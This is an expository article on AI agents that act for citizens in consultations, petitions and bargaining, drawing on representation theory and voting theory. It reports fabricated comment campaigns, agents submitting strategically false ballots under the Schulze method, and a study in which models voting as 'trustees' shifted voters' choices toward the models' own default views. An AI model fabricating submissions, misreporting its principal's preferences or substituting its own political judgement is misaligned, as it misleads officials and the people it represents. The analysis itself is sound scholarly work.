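# AI agents that lobby, petition and negotiate for citizens

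## What a political AI agent is and where it can speak

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that can carry out a task in several steps by reading documents, searching the web, filling in forms and sending messages. A political AI agent does this for someone who wants something from government. It can write to a legislator, answer a public consultation, object to a building project, or negotiate with other people's agents over how to split a budget.

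The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. An *advocacy agent* is an AI system that a principal has authorised to argue, petition or negotiate for them in politics. The *provider* is the company or body that supplies the agent or the model under it. The agent and the model may come from different companies, since a small firm can build its agent on a model rented from a large one. The principal, agent and provider resemble a client, a lawyer and a law firm. However, professional rules generally bar a law firm from acting for both sides of a dispute, whereas a single provider may well supply the agents of a developer, local residents and the councillor who reads their letters.

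People already use AI a good deal to deal with government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) report in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that Iscenko and colleagues classified about 1% of requests to Google's chatbot Gemini as help with government interaction. That figure also covers nonpolitical requests, such as help understanding a benefits form.

### One agent, one consultation

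Suppose a hospital porter works nights, and the regional transport authority proposes to cancel the 4 a.m. bus that takes her home. She has never responded to a public consultation, but some months ago she set up an advocacy agent.

The porter's agent began with an interview about where she works, how she travels, which public services she depends on and what she would like changed. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that also starts with interviews. They take place before any agent talks to another, so that the first opinions voiced in the group do not pull everyone else's towards them. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the porter's agent writes a summary of the interview to a file, and its software gives the model that file each time it works for her. Any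 interview details missing from the summary are unavailable to the agent.

Once a day, a timer starts the agent, which checks the lists of open consultations against the profile. It finds the bus proposal, reads the supporting documents, and notices that the authority's passenger counts stop at midnight. It drafts 300 words that point out this flaw and include her account of the journey home.

The consultation also asks whether passengers would pay a higher fare to keep the service, and her profile doesn't show whether she would. The agent can guess from her other views, leave the question blank, or ask her. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, favours asking. The proxy it describes would act alone when its owner's past behaviour makes her position clear, ask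 her when it doesn't, and consult her as often as she finds appropriate.

The agent submits the comment, either after she approves the draft or under a standing permission she gave at the start, and sends her a copy. If it misread her views, she can correct her profile, but she usually can't change the comment after the closing date. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where agents already carry out nearly all of these steps, though in debates among the platform's users rather than in submissions to government.

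### The channels

What the porter's comment can achieve depends on where it goes, because public bodies take in messages for quite different reasons.

Federal agencies in the United States make most of their major regulations through *notice and comment*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written "data, views, or arguments", considers the relevant material and explains the basis of the final rule. Courts can set the rule aside if the agency ignored a significant objection, but they do not consider which side sent more comments. The procedure exists largely to give officials information they lack. An agency may have to respond to a single comment showing that a cost estimate rests on a wrong figure, but it has to do very little about fifty thousand copies of a slogan. An agent is useful here if it brings out something its principal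 knows or finds a flaw in the documents, but not if it only repeats the same comment.

No such procedure governs letters to legislators. No statute requires a member of Congress to weigh a letter's argument or answer it, and the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the constitutional right to petition the government does not oblige officials to listen. Legislators consider their mail anyway because they want to win the next election, and letters are evidence of how many people in the district care about an issue and how strongly. They therefore look at the number of letters, the senders' addresses and, to some extent, the effort each letter took. When AI makes letters easy to draft, effort becomes a less reliable sign of how strongly the sender cares.

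A petition's influence depends mainly on how many people sign it. On the UK Parliament's site, the government responds in writing to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers the subject for debate at 100,000. Each signature has to represent one eligible person who agrees with the text, so an agent should sign for someone only if it has established that they agree.

Planning objections succeed through their arguments and, to a limited extent, their number. An English council deciding a building application must take into account "material considerations" such as traffic, noise or loss of daylight, which generally don't include an objector's fear for the value of his house. A sound objection about drainage can therefore outweigh a hundred that raise no material consideration. But in many councils, once objections pass a set number, a committee of elected councillors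 decides the application instead of an official.

Bargaining between agents is the newest channel and so far has no legal standing of its own. In one of the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, groups of five agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Such a result binds nobody unless the principals, or a public body, have agreed beforehand to honour it. Bargaining also requires a fuller profile of the principal than an objection does. Besides knowing what she wants, the agent has to know what she would give up to get it and how far it may go before it must ask her.

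### Assisted, delegated and fabricated messages

An official who opens a message usually sees only some text and a name, and very different things can lie behind them.

An *assisted* message is one that a person writes with AI and sends personally. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track in Sydney whose operators were at risk of losing their lease and appealed for support on social media. Their community used AI to help make 3,682 submissions on the development application, nearly all in favour. The City of Sydney's previous record was 800. The operator said the 345,000 words, about 94 per submission, would take council staff 45 days to read. By Scully and Henderson's account, the submissions came from supporters who had chosen to make them.

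A *delegated* message is one that an agent wrote and sent with its principal's authorisation. On Habermolt, for example, a user can tell an agent to look for new debates at set intervals. The agent can then post an opinion in one of them without the user having seen either the debate or the opinion.

A *fabricated* message is sent in the name of someone who did not authorise it or does not exist. *AI and Political Lobbying*, a January 2023 essay by Sanders and Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes a 2019 test in which a Harvard undergraduate used a text-generation program to submit 1,001 comments to a government consultation on Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The comments appeared to come from a thousand members of the public.

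These cases are classified by what a person authorised, regardless of how much of the text a machine wrote. The Sydney submissions would count as assisted even if a machine wrote every word, because a person sent each one. Authorisation also has a scope. If the porter let her agent write about transport and it comments on asylum policy in her name, that comment is fabricated, even if the agent guessed her opinion correctly. Some borderline cases fit these categories awkwardly. Someone who approves forty drafts in a minute is sending assisted messages by the definition, although in practice she has delegated the work.

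A *mass comment campaign* is an organised effort that produces many similar submissions to one consultation. These submissions can be assisted, delegated or fabricated, so their number doesn't show which kind they are either. A paid or centrally run campaign is *astroturfing* when its organisers make it look like spontaneous public opinion.

The damage a fabricated message does depends on the channel. Invented signatures ruin a petition because its value lies entirely in its signatures. But if a regulator receives a correct observation about a cost estimate, it is still correct even if the commenter was invented.

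### Where the idea came from

Proposals for political software agents predate today's AI agents. *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005) proposed using mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another, to help developers build applications for civic activities such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate. *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* (Hilbert, 2007) described "deliberationware", in which software agents feed everyone's opinions into a system that sorts the arguments and looks for a common will. Anthis and colleagues list Hilbert among the forerunners of the agent representative. This is only partly right, because he wanted to find the common will without delegation or representation, and his agents serve the shared system more than they serve any one citizen.

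The physicist César Hidalgo gave the idea of a personal representative a clearer form in 2018, when he introduced *augmented democracy*. His site *Augmented Democracy* defines it as the use of digital twins to let people take part directly in many decisions. A *digital twin* is a model built from data about one person to predict that person's choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explains the appeal in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Parties offer policies in bundles, which spares voters from judging every item but leaves many of them with items they dislike. Software that took over some of that judging would let citizens choose policy by policy. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for "voting avatars" that debate and vote on behalf of each citizen, but neither Grandi nor Hidalgo had a language model capable of the job.

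Such models existed by early 2023, and the first political experiments with them focused on companies. *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was given summaries of bills before Congress and descriptions of companies' businesses, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, a modest improvement on the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "no". The version released just before it scored only 52.2%.

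When the model classified a bill as relevant, it also drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor. Nay prints one written for the drug maker Alkermes. The letter warmly supports a bill under which Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, would negotiate drug prices, and its only request is for some extra incentives for companies to take part. The letter is fluent, but a drug company might be expected to oppose such a bill, and Alkermes could well have been appalled by the letter.

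In an essay on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier feared a more capable system that maps political networks, finds the legislator with the most leverage over a policy, and works out which message to send and when. They acknowledged that such a tool could give lobbying power to people who have none, but thought it more likely to strengthen those who already have plenty, since lobbying also takes money and insiders with access to legislators.

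Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) goes further than most earlier work. It proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes as their political delegate, so that a large country could return to direct democracy without asking its people to spend their evenings on legislation. Unlike a digital twin, which predicts what someone would choose, Lavi's agent makes the choice. Its votes count directly, whereas a human official considers an agent's comment, letter or objection before the decision and can discount a bad argument.

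### The hope and the worries

The hope is that these agents would give a voice to people who lack the time or expertise to take part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of local government proceedings, which residents' agents could attend when the residents cannot.

One worry concerns legitimacy. People form their political opinions partly by arguing with one another, as AI Frontiers points out, so if agents do the arguing and report the result, the people they represent may end up with few convictions of their own. An agent's provider could also distort what millions of people appear to want, although Gudiño-Rosero thinks being able to switch between competing providers offers some protection. Agents may also be unequal, and *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes two possible outcomes, one in which affluent people pull ahead with premium agents and one in which grassroots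 groups gain capacities they lacked. Finally, agents could cause what Schmitz and colleagues call agentic flooding, surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain an unprepared public service.

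## When an agent's words count as the citizen's own

When the transport authority files the porter's comment under her name, it treats the agent as her representative. Political theorists have long argued about what entitles anyone to that role. They mostly had members of parliament in mind, but much of the argument also applies to AI agents.

### Standing in for someone

The modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing people as making them present again where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin distinguished several aspects of representation. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives representatives their standing. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish or dismiss their representatives, or at least to see whether they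 have been responsive. But a properly elected member can still neglect the job, so Pitkin located its substance in serving people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes.

When a person's wishes conflict with their interests, a *delegate* follows the wishes, while a *trustee* follows his or her own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he would betray them if he sacrificed his judgement to their opinion. He reasoned that Parliament decides for one nation and is not a congress of ambassadors from rival interests. The porter's agent, however, is such an ambassador. It argues her side and somebody else decides, so Burke's reason for independent judgement doesn't apply to it.

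The agent might be justified in using its own judgement because it has read the authority's documents and the porter hasn't. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has pointed out that the old debate over whether representatives should be delegates or trustees combines three separate questions: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions. An agent could aim only at the porter's good, use its own judgement about which argument will work, and defer to her as soon as she overrules it.

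Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a model judges the ends as well. They had a model invent a hundred American voters, then asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to vote for each of them in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, in one version, it scored how well the voter would fare under a "yes" and under a "no" in each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores:

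U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the later years more weight. The vote went to the option with the larger total.

On subjects where experts largely agree, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters to nearly all of them. On contested subjects, the votes moved towards the model's default, the position it gave when it wasn't representing a voter. GPT-4o's votes matched its default for 63% of voters when it acted as a delegate and for 83% when it acted as a trustee focused on the long term. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' defaults agreed with the experts on all the subjects where experts largely agree, so either good judgement or a pull towards the default could have produced those votes. The voters were also fictional, so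 nobody can ask them which vote they would have wanted. Still, if a citizen lets an agent decide what is good for her, it may well act on the model's default political views.

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes two kinds of representative who are neither delegates nor trustees. *Anticipatory* representatives do what they expect voters to approve at the next election. *Gyroscopic* representatives follow their own convictions, and voters choose them because they share those convictions. Neither kind meets the standards of accountability that suit politicians who are judged by whether they keep their promises. An advocacy agent can work like either kind, by guessing what the porter will approve when she reads her copy or by running unattended on a profile that already contains her views.

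According to Mansbridge's *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005), a principal can leave a representative largely unsupervised if the representative already wants what the principal wants and the principal has good information about that. The porter can get better information than most voters because she can ask her agent twenty questions and compare its answers with her own. But that information becomes out of date if the provider changes the model the following week.

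Mansbridge also thinks that tight control does harm. She cites an experiment in which people who had been paid to solve puzzles later did fewer of them for free than people who had never been paid. Software has no intrinsic motivation to lose. Checking an agent takes some of its principal's time but doesn't make the agent work any worse, so the case for leaving it unchecked is weaker than the case for trusting a like-minded politician.

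### Four tests and three messages

These theories suggest four tests for an advocacy agent. It is *authorised* if the citizen knowingly gave it the power to speak for her on this subject in this channel and has not withdrawn that power. It is *faithful* if it states views she holds, about as strongly as she holds them, and facts that are true of her. It is *correctable* if she learns what it sent in time to amend or withdraw the message, and can change or dismiss the agent. It is *disclosed* if the recipient can tell that an agent took part and how much of the message she saw.

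Correcting an agent depends on records. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes accountability as having to answer, after the fact, to those with a legitimate claim in an agent's work, and notes that an agent may have to decide in advance what information to keep. If the porter's agent keeps only the final text, she can see that it misstated her view but can't tell why it did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a group's informal representative just by treating their words as the group's, even if the speaker doesn't know this is happening. Officials do something similar whenever they log a comment as a citizen's opinion. They need disclosure of how the comment was produced to judge whether they should log it that way.

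In the first case, the porter reads and approves a letter before it is sent. She authorises that particular text and has the chance to correct it. The letter is faithful if she really read it, including any sentence about how many years she has taken the bus. Disclosure matters least in this case because she adopts the letter's contents by sending it, as she would if her sister had drafted it. The recipient is misled only if they assume from the polished prose that she spent an evening writing it.

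A comment sent on a standing instruction is harder to count as the citizen's own, because she wrote the instruction before she knew what the authority would propose. Suppose she told the agent to oppose any cut to night buses, and the authority now offers to replace the 4 a.m. bus with a free taxi on demand. If the agent follows her instruction literally, it will object, but she would probably be delighted with the change. Judges have the same trouble with statutes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, blamed it on our ignorance of future facts and the vagueness of our aims. The agent can reduce the risk of misrepresenting her by showing her the draft and holding it until the day before the consultation closes. If she doesn't respond and the agent sends it anyway, the authority ought to know that she has never read it.

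Now suppose the porter's agent finds a consultation on putting fluoride in the water, a subject she has never thought about. The agent can only predict what she would say. The policy-by-policy choice that Gudiño-Rosero describes would probably involve many such cases, since few people have a view on every proposal. Even if such predictions were right four times in five, ten thousand comments would include about two thousand that stated the opposite of what their principals would have said. An authority might reasonably use the whole set as a rough opinion poll. But a comment saying that the porter supports fluoridation would be false, because she has no view on it. It may be true that her agent predicts she would support it.

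The proxy that AI Frontiers describes could also guess its owner's view and check it with her before submitting it, and she would learn how far to rely on the proxy. Her agreement would still be imperfect evidence that the guess was right. Constructivist theorists hold that being represented partly shapes what people want, and someone who reads a fluent paragraph explaining why she favours fluoride may start to favour it.

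### A formal definition

Computer scientists have tried to say exactly when an agent stands in for a person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, start from a group of people and a decision procedure, τ. They write π* for the way the real participants behave, meaning what each would say at every point in the process, and π̃ for the same group with agents in one or more of the seats. The procedure turns what everyone says into an outcome, ω, and Q(ω) records how good that outcome is for each participant. How far the agents fall short is then

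max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

where E is the average over chance, L measures the distance between the two averages, and "max" picks the worst case among the procedures and the ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. If the result is zero, the participants do as well, on average, as they would have done had they all taken part in person.

Jarrett and colleagues considered requiring an agent to copy the person's behaviour perfectly, but decided against it. The porter's agent doesn't need to copy her spelling to try to save her bus. A copy that is close at each step can also drift a long way from the person over several rounds.

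The researchers tested the idea on records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each member wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers then had other models write the criticisms instead. When they replaced one member and asked a larger model to compare the revised statements, even the weakest stand-in, a small model with no training for the task, fell only 13% short of the best possible score. When they replaced everyone, it fell 30% short. They attributed the smaller shortfall with one replacement to the drafting model, which tended to ignore criticisms that stood out from the rest. A second measure, which estimated how far members would agree with the revised statement, penalised the untrained models even when they replaced only one person.

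So an agent that represents its principal badly can still meet the definition if the principal's contribution would have made little difference anyway. In a consultation with fifty thousand comments, the porter's agent could argue against her or send nothing without changing the outcome. The definition can exclude this agent only if the procedures considered include some in which one person's contribution decides the outcome.

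The definition also leaves out authorisation. A stranger who copied the porter's behaviour perfectly and commented without her knowledge would count as her representative.

The definition also leaves out changes of mind, though this is less obvious. It covers how she would answer arguments during the process, if the agent has learned this about her, but it treats her preferences as fixed and values the outcome by them. If an hour with the driver of the 4 a.m. bus would have changed what she wanted, the formula would still score the result by her original wishes. Anthis and colleagues found that people changed their views on policy more when they joined a discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them, even though everyone else in the discussion was an AI agent. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations that help design decision procedures, and say they are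 not advocating them as substitutes for human accountability.

### Objections and replies

Some critics hold that taking part has a value no agent can supply. People who argue with their neighbours, for instance, learn what the neighbours need. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) treats AI representatives as a plausible way to raise turnout but calls participation "irreplaceable". *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand one another's, without speaking for them. Citizens seem to agree, since most of the 746 people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues preferred taking part themselves to being represented.

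The reply is that many people would otherwise take no part at all. In the Swiss town of Aarau, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people, about 12%, voted on how to spend a public budget. The porter is asleep during the public meeting and would go unheard without an agent. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover people who would have gone to the meeting and now stay at home, or an authority that stops holding meetings because the agents have already commented.

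Agents also make letters easier to write, so a letter becomes weaker evidence that its sender cares strongly. Suppose the strength of feeling about a bus route is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among 1,000 residents. If writing a letter takes enough effort that only those above 60 do it, the council gets 400 letters from people who average 80. If agents reduce the effort so that everyone above 10 writes, the council gets 900 letters and the average falls to 55. A councillor who assumes each letter took as much effort as before will badly overestimate how strongly residents feel.

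But even before agents, whether people wrote in depended on their spare time and education as well as their concern. The porter may stay silent with a concern of 90 because writing after a night shift would take an effort of 95, while a retired lawyer with a concern of 20 writes because it takes him an effort of only 10. A council could gauge concern by giving everyone the same small number of submissions a year, so that sending one means giving up another. This would not favour people with free evenings, but it would require an identity check.

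Officials also have reason to want someone answerable behind an argument. A councillor at a hearing can ask a resident what she meant, and the resident risks embarrassment if she made something up. Mansbridge calls accountability deliberative when both sides ask questions and give answers. In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), Lavi would let owners decide how much freedom to give their agents, but admits that people who give opinions without responsibility for the consequences may become capricious. An agent can answer questions about a drainage survey faster than its principal could, but it has no reputation among the neighbours to lose. The practical answer is to put the principal's name and a way to contact her on the comment, and to have her answer for what it says about her life.

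The objection to inferring a citizen's position is that predicted consent is not consent. Salkin's account of authorisation requires a conscious grant of power. Her test for when an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group is looser. It accepts a speaker who "has or would have" the group's authorisation, provided that the speaker is willing, is likely to know enough, and faces no other unanswered reason against it. Defenders of inference could borrow that phrase, but Salkin is writing about groups that often have no practical way to authorise anyone. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted for much the same reason, that they can't ask. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that can text the citizen.

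### Lobbyists, unions and form letters

Politics had intermediaries before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lobbyists, charities and corporations already speak for citizens who never elected them, and that lobbyists have written legislation word for word. A union speaks on subjects that many members have never considered, and some members disagree with what it says. In form-letter campaigns, thousands of people sign sentences written by one organiser.

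A good advocacy agent compares fairly well with these on the four tests. A union member authorises the union by joining and can correct it mainly by voting in its elections or leaving, whereas the porter can rewrite her agent's instructions in a minute. The union is better on disclosure, though, because it speaks in its own name. When it says that it represents 40,000 workers, a minister understands that not all of them have studied the proposal. The minister gets no such warning when 40,000 agents each write "I". A form letter also uses the first person, but each sender at least had the chance to read it. An agent that infers what a citizen wants would therefore do better to follow the union's example, by writing in the third person and stating its basis for speaking.

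### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right of the people "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", and it doesn't require them to write the petition themselves. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988) the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado law that made it a crime to pay people to collect signatures for a ballot measure, partly because the ban reduced the number of voices carrying the petitioners' message. That case concerned human helpers, but a ban on using software to write to government would burden citizens in much the same way. The burden would be heaviest for people who write with difficulty or in a second language.

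In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985) the Court held that the right to petition gives no absolute immunity for libel, so if the porter's agent invents an accusation against a bus company manager, the porter can't defend it merely by pointing out that it appeared in a petition. The law on disclosure is less settled. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists reveal who was paying them, but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A duty to declare the use of AI would probably be easier to defend when imposed on a firm that runs campaigns for money than on a resident who had help with one letter.

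These cases give the tool no right of its own. The law protects printing presses for the sake of publishers and readers. One could argue that the public's interest in hearing an agent's output protects that output, even if the agent is not a speaker. Character Technologies, a chatbot company, made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech.

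If an agent files a comment on nobody's behalf, the comment is not a citizen's petition, and an agency can discard it without wronging anyone. A provider that sends comments on its own initiative may have a right to petition, but only in its own name. If the porter's agent infers her views and sends a comment without asking her, that is an intermediate case. The smaller her part in the comment, the harder it would be for a court to find that it was her petition and protect it.

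## How voting and bargaining theory combine many people's interests

Suppose each of a street's hundred residents has an agent that reports her wishes perfectly. The council still has to turn those reports into one decision. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority voting, is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one collective result. Two sensible rules can produce different results from the same reports.

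### One street, three results

A council is considering limits on night-time deliveries to shops on a street with 100 residents. It could adopt a strict rule, a moderate rule or no rule, and the residents' agents rank the options as follows.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | strict | moderate | none |
| 15 | moderate | strict | none |
| 40 | none | moderate | strict |

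If the council counts first choices, the strict rule wins with 45 votes. If it compares the options two at a time, the moderate rule wins. It beats the strict rule by 55 to 45, because the 40 people who want no rule prefer the moderate rule to the strict one, and it beats no rule by 60 to 40. If the council counts messages, and the agents of those 40 people send five each while everyone else's send one, "no rule" wins with 200 of the 260 messages.

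Counting messages is a poor way to combine people's interests because it gives more weight to those who send more, and campaigns have inflated the counts in real consultations. Making agents faithful wouldn't prevent this, since an agent could send five messages for one resident that all truthfully state what the resident wants.

Choosing between counting first choices and comparing pairs is harder. The strict rule wins on first choices, but 55 residents prefer the moderate rule, which wins on pairs even though only 15 people rank it first. The moderate rule probably has the better claim, because it leaves nobody with their last choice. However, the rankings don't show how much anyone cares. If the lorries wake 45 people every night and hardly affect the rest, the strict rule may do more good.

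### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no cleverer way of counting rankings would remove every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that accept any set of individual rankings and turn them into one consistent collective ranking, and he asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
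- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two against each other, and not on where they place some other option.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can meet all three conditions.

Counting first choices violates the condition about other options. In the street example, it ranks the strict rule above the moderate one by 45 votes to 15. If the 40 opponents decide that a moderate rule is better than none and move it to the top of their rankings, the moderate rule leads the strict one by 55 to 45. Yet nobody has changed their mind about those two rules, because the opponents already preferred moderate to strict.

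Comparing pairs by majority vote meets this condition, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, as the next example shows.

Arrow's result concerns rankings, so a council could avoid it by asking for scores out of ten and adding them up. An agent that knows its principal well could supply these scores easily. But the council would have to assume that one resident's eight means the same as another's, and every agent would have a reason to report ten for its principal's favourite and zero for everything else.

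### How the Schulze method resolves a cycle

Nine members of a residents' association are choosing between three plans. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B (6 to 3), B to C (7 to 2), and C to A (5 to 4). Whichever plan wins, most members would rather have one of the others.

In 1997, Markus Schulze proposed a voting method that resolves such cycles. Schulze (2018) reports in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, which he still updates, that more than 200 organisations with over four million members use the method, including the software project Debian and the foundation behind Wikipedia. Low and colleagues use it on Habermolt to pick one consensus statement from the agents' rankings. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method in five steps.

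1. For each pair of options, count how many voters prefer each one.
2. Subtract to get the margin. Here A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1.
3. Look for paths from one option to another. A loses to C directly, but A beats B and B beats C, which makes a path from A to C. A path is only as strong as its weakest link, so this one has a strength of 3.
4. For each pair, find the strongest path in each direction.
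5. An option wins if its strongest path to every rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest path back.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 3 | B to C to A: 1 |
| A and C | A to B to C: 3 | C to A: 1 |
| B and C | B to C: 5 | C to A to B: 1 |

Plan A wins because it has the stronger path against both rivals. The method in effect overrides the 5 to 4 majority for C over A, the narrowest in the cycle. When one option beats every other head to head, the method always elects it, so it would choose the moderate rule in the street example.

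### When a false ballot pays

The three members who rank the plans B, C, A got their last choice. If their agents report C, B, A instead, five of the nine ballots put C first, C beats both rivals by 5 to 4, and the Schulze method elects it. The three members prefer C to A, so they benefit when their agents misstate their favourite.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that changing the voting rule can't entirely remove the temptation to misreport preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions. There must be at least three options, each of which can win under some set of ballots. The rule must always pick the same single winner from the same ballots, and it must not make one voter a dictator. Under any such rule, some voter can get a better result by misreporting for at least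 one set of ballots.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single voter, whereas three act together in the example. But once two of them have switched, A and C tie. If the association breaks ties in favour of A, the third member's false ballot is then enough to elect C.

The theorem doesn't show how often such chances come up or how hard they are to spot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks had only partial information about the other ballots, such as who would win if everyone voted honestly. They learned to exploit the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. They did badly against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, even though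 someone who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The study did not test the Schulze method.

Not knowing how others will vote therefore offers some protection, but agents could weaken that protection. An agent might predict how its user's neighbours will vote from their public comments, or ask the neighbours' agents. A provider that supplies several of the agents might already know how their users plan to vote.

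Some theorists hoped that elections would also be protected by the difficulty of calculating a profitable misreport. For several methods, including Borda, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure solves every large case quickly. But Gaspers and colleagues proved that under the Schulze method, a computer can quickly work out whether a group of any size can make its candidate win. If it can, every member can submit the same ballot. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) extends the result to voters with unequal weights, as might arise if one agent cast votes for many people. In an election with few options, the difficulty offers little protection under any method, because five options have only 120 possible rankings and an agent can try them all.

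Most people don't vote strategically, because they would have to guess how others will vote and work out which ballot would help them most, usually for a tiny chance of changing the result. An agent could do this with almost no effort for every committee and local ballot in which the person it represents takes part, so strategic voting could well become routine in small groups. In an election with many thousands of voters, one false ballot still makes almost no difference unless many agents coordinate.

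There is little direct evidence so far on how often language models discover profitable misreports. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no published figure, and built a test of 600 five-voter elections to measure it. As a baseline, they calculated that a voter who filled in a ballot at random would do better than an honest voter in 22% of the elections where misreporting could help. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which agents ranked the partners they wanted. Agents that misreported got better partners under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, but often ended up worse off under a more complicated one called EADA.

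A principal can reasonably want her agent both to state her views and to get her the best result, but the ballot C, B, A does only the second. It also misinforms officials, because the association's records now show five people whose favourite is C when there are really two.

Requiring agents to be honest wouldn't fully prevent misrepresentation, since people can mislead their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people choose what to reveal to an AI representative when they expect it to affect the group's decision. A resident who thinks others will exaggerate may exaggerate in her interview, and her honest agent will repeat the exaggeration.

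In some choices, people gain nothing by exaggerating. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their favourite, the council can put all the favourites in order and choose the middle one, the median. On the street, that is the moderate rule. A supporter of the strict rule is already at one end of the line, so she can't pull the median towards her by exaggerating. The association's three plans don't fit on a line in this way.

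The false ballots also elected C, although seven of the nine members prefer B to C. The four members who like A best could have offered to rank B first if the other three reported honestly, and both groups would have done better than under C. Agents could propose and settle such a deal in seconds.

### Why small interests out-organise large ones

Deals and campaigns need someone to organise them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups tend to organise better than large ones, even when the large groups have more at stake.

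Suppose a firm earns £9,000 from running a warehouse at night, and the noise costs each of 1,000 residents £12. The residents have the larger interest, because they lose £12,000 in total. If one more letter of complaint raises the chance of ending the noise by one in a thousand, the letter is worth £12 to the residents as a group but only 1.2 pence to the person who writes it. If writing it takes £3 worth of effort, each resident is better off leaving it to somebody else. The firm hires a lobbyist because it keeps everything it wins.

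Members of a small group can also see who hasn't contributed, and one of them may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign. Olson thought large groups mostly organise when they can compel people to join or offer something that only members get, as unions do with insurance.

If an agent can send a letter for a penny, even a resident who thinks only of herself gains by sending it. Groups that Olson expected to stay silent could then speak up, which may be the best argument for advocacy agents. The firm will also have agents, but it could already make its case without them.

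### Bargaining after Coase

The residents can write to the council and ask it to decide, but they could also deal with the firm directly. Another economist, Ronald Coase, argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if it is clear who has which rights and bargaining is easy enough, the people affected by a nuisance can reach the arrangement with the greatest total value to them. The usual obstacle is *transaction costs*, the time, effort and money it takes to find one another, negotiate and enforce the deal.

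*The Coasean Singularity?* makes the economic case that AI agents will cut these costs dramatically. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies the idea to local politics in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a collective price for accepting the increase.

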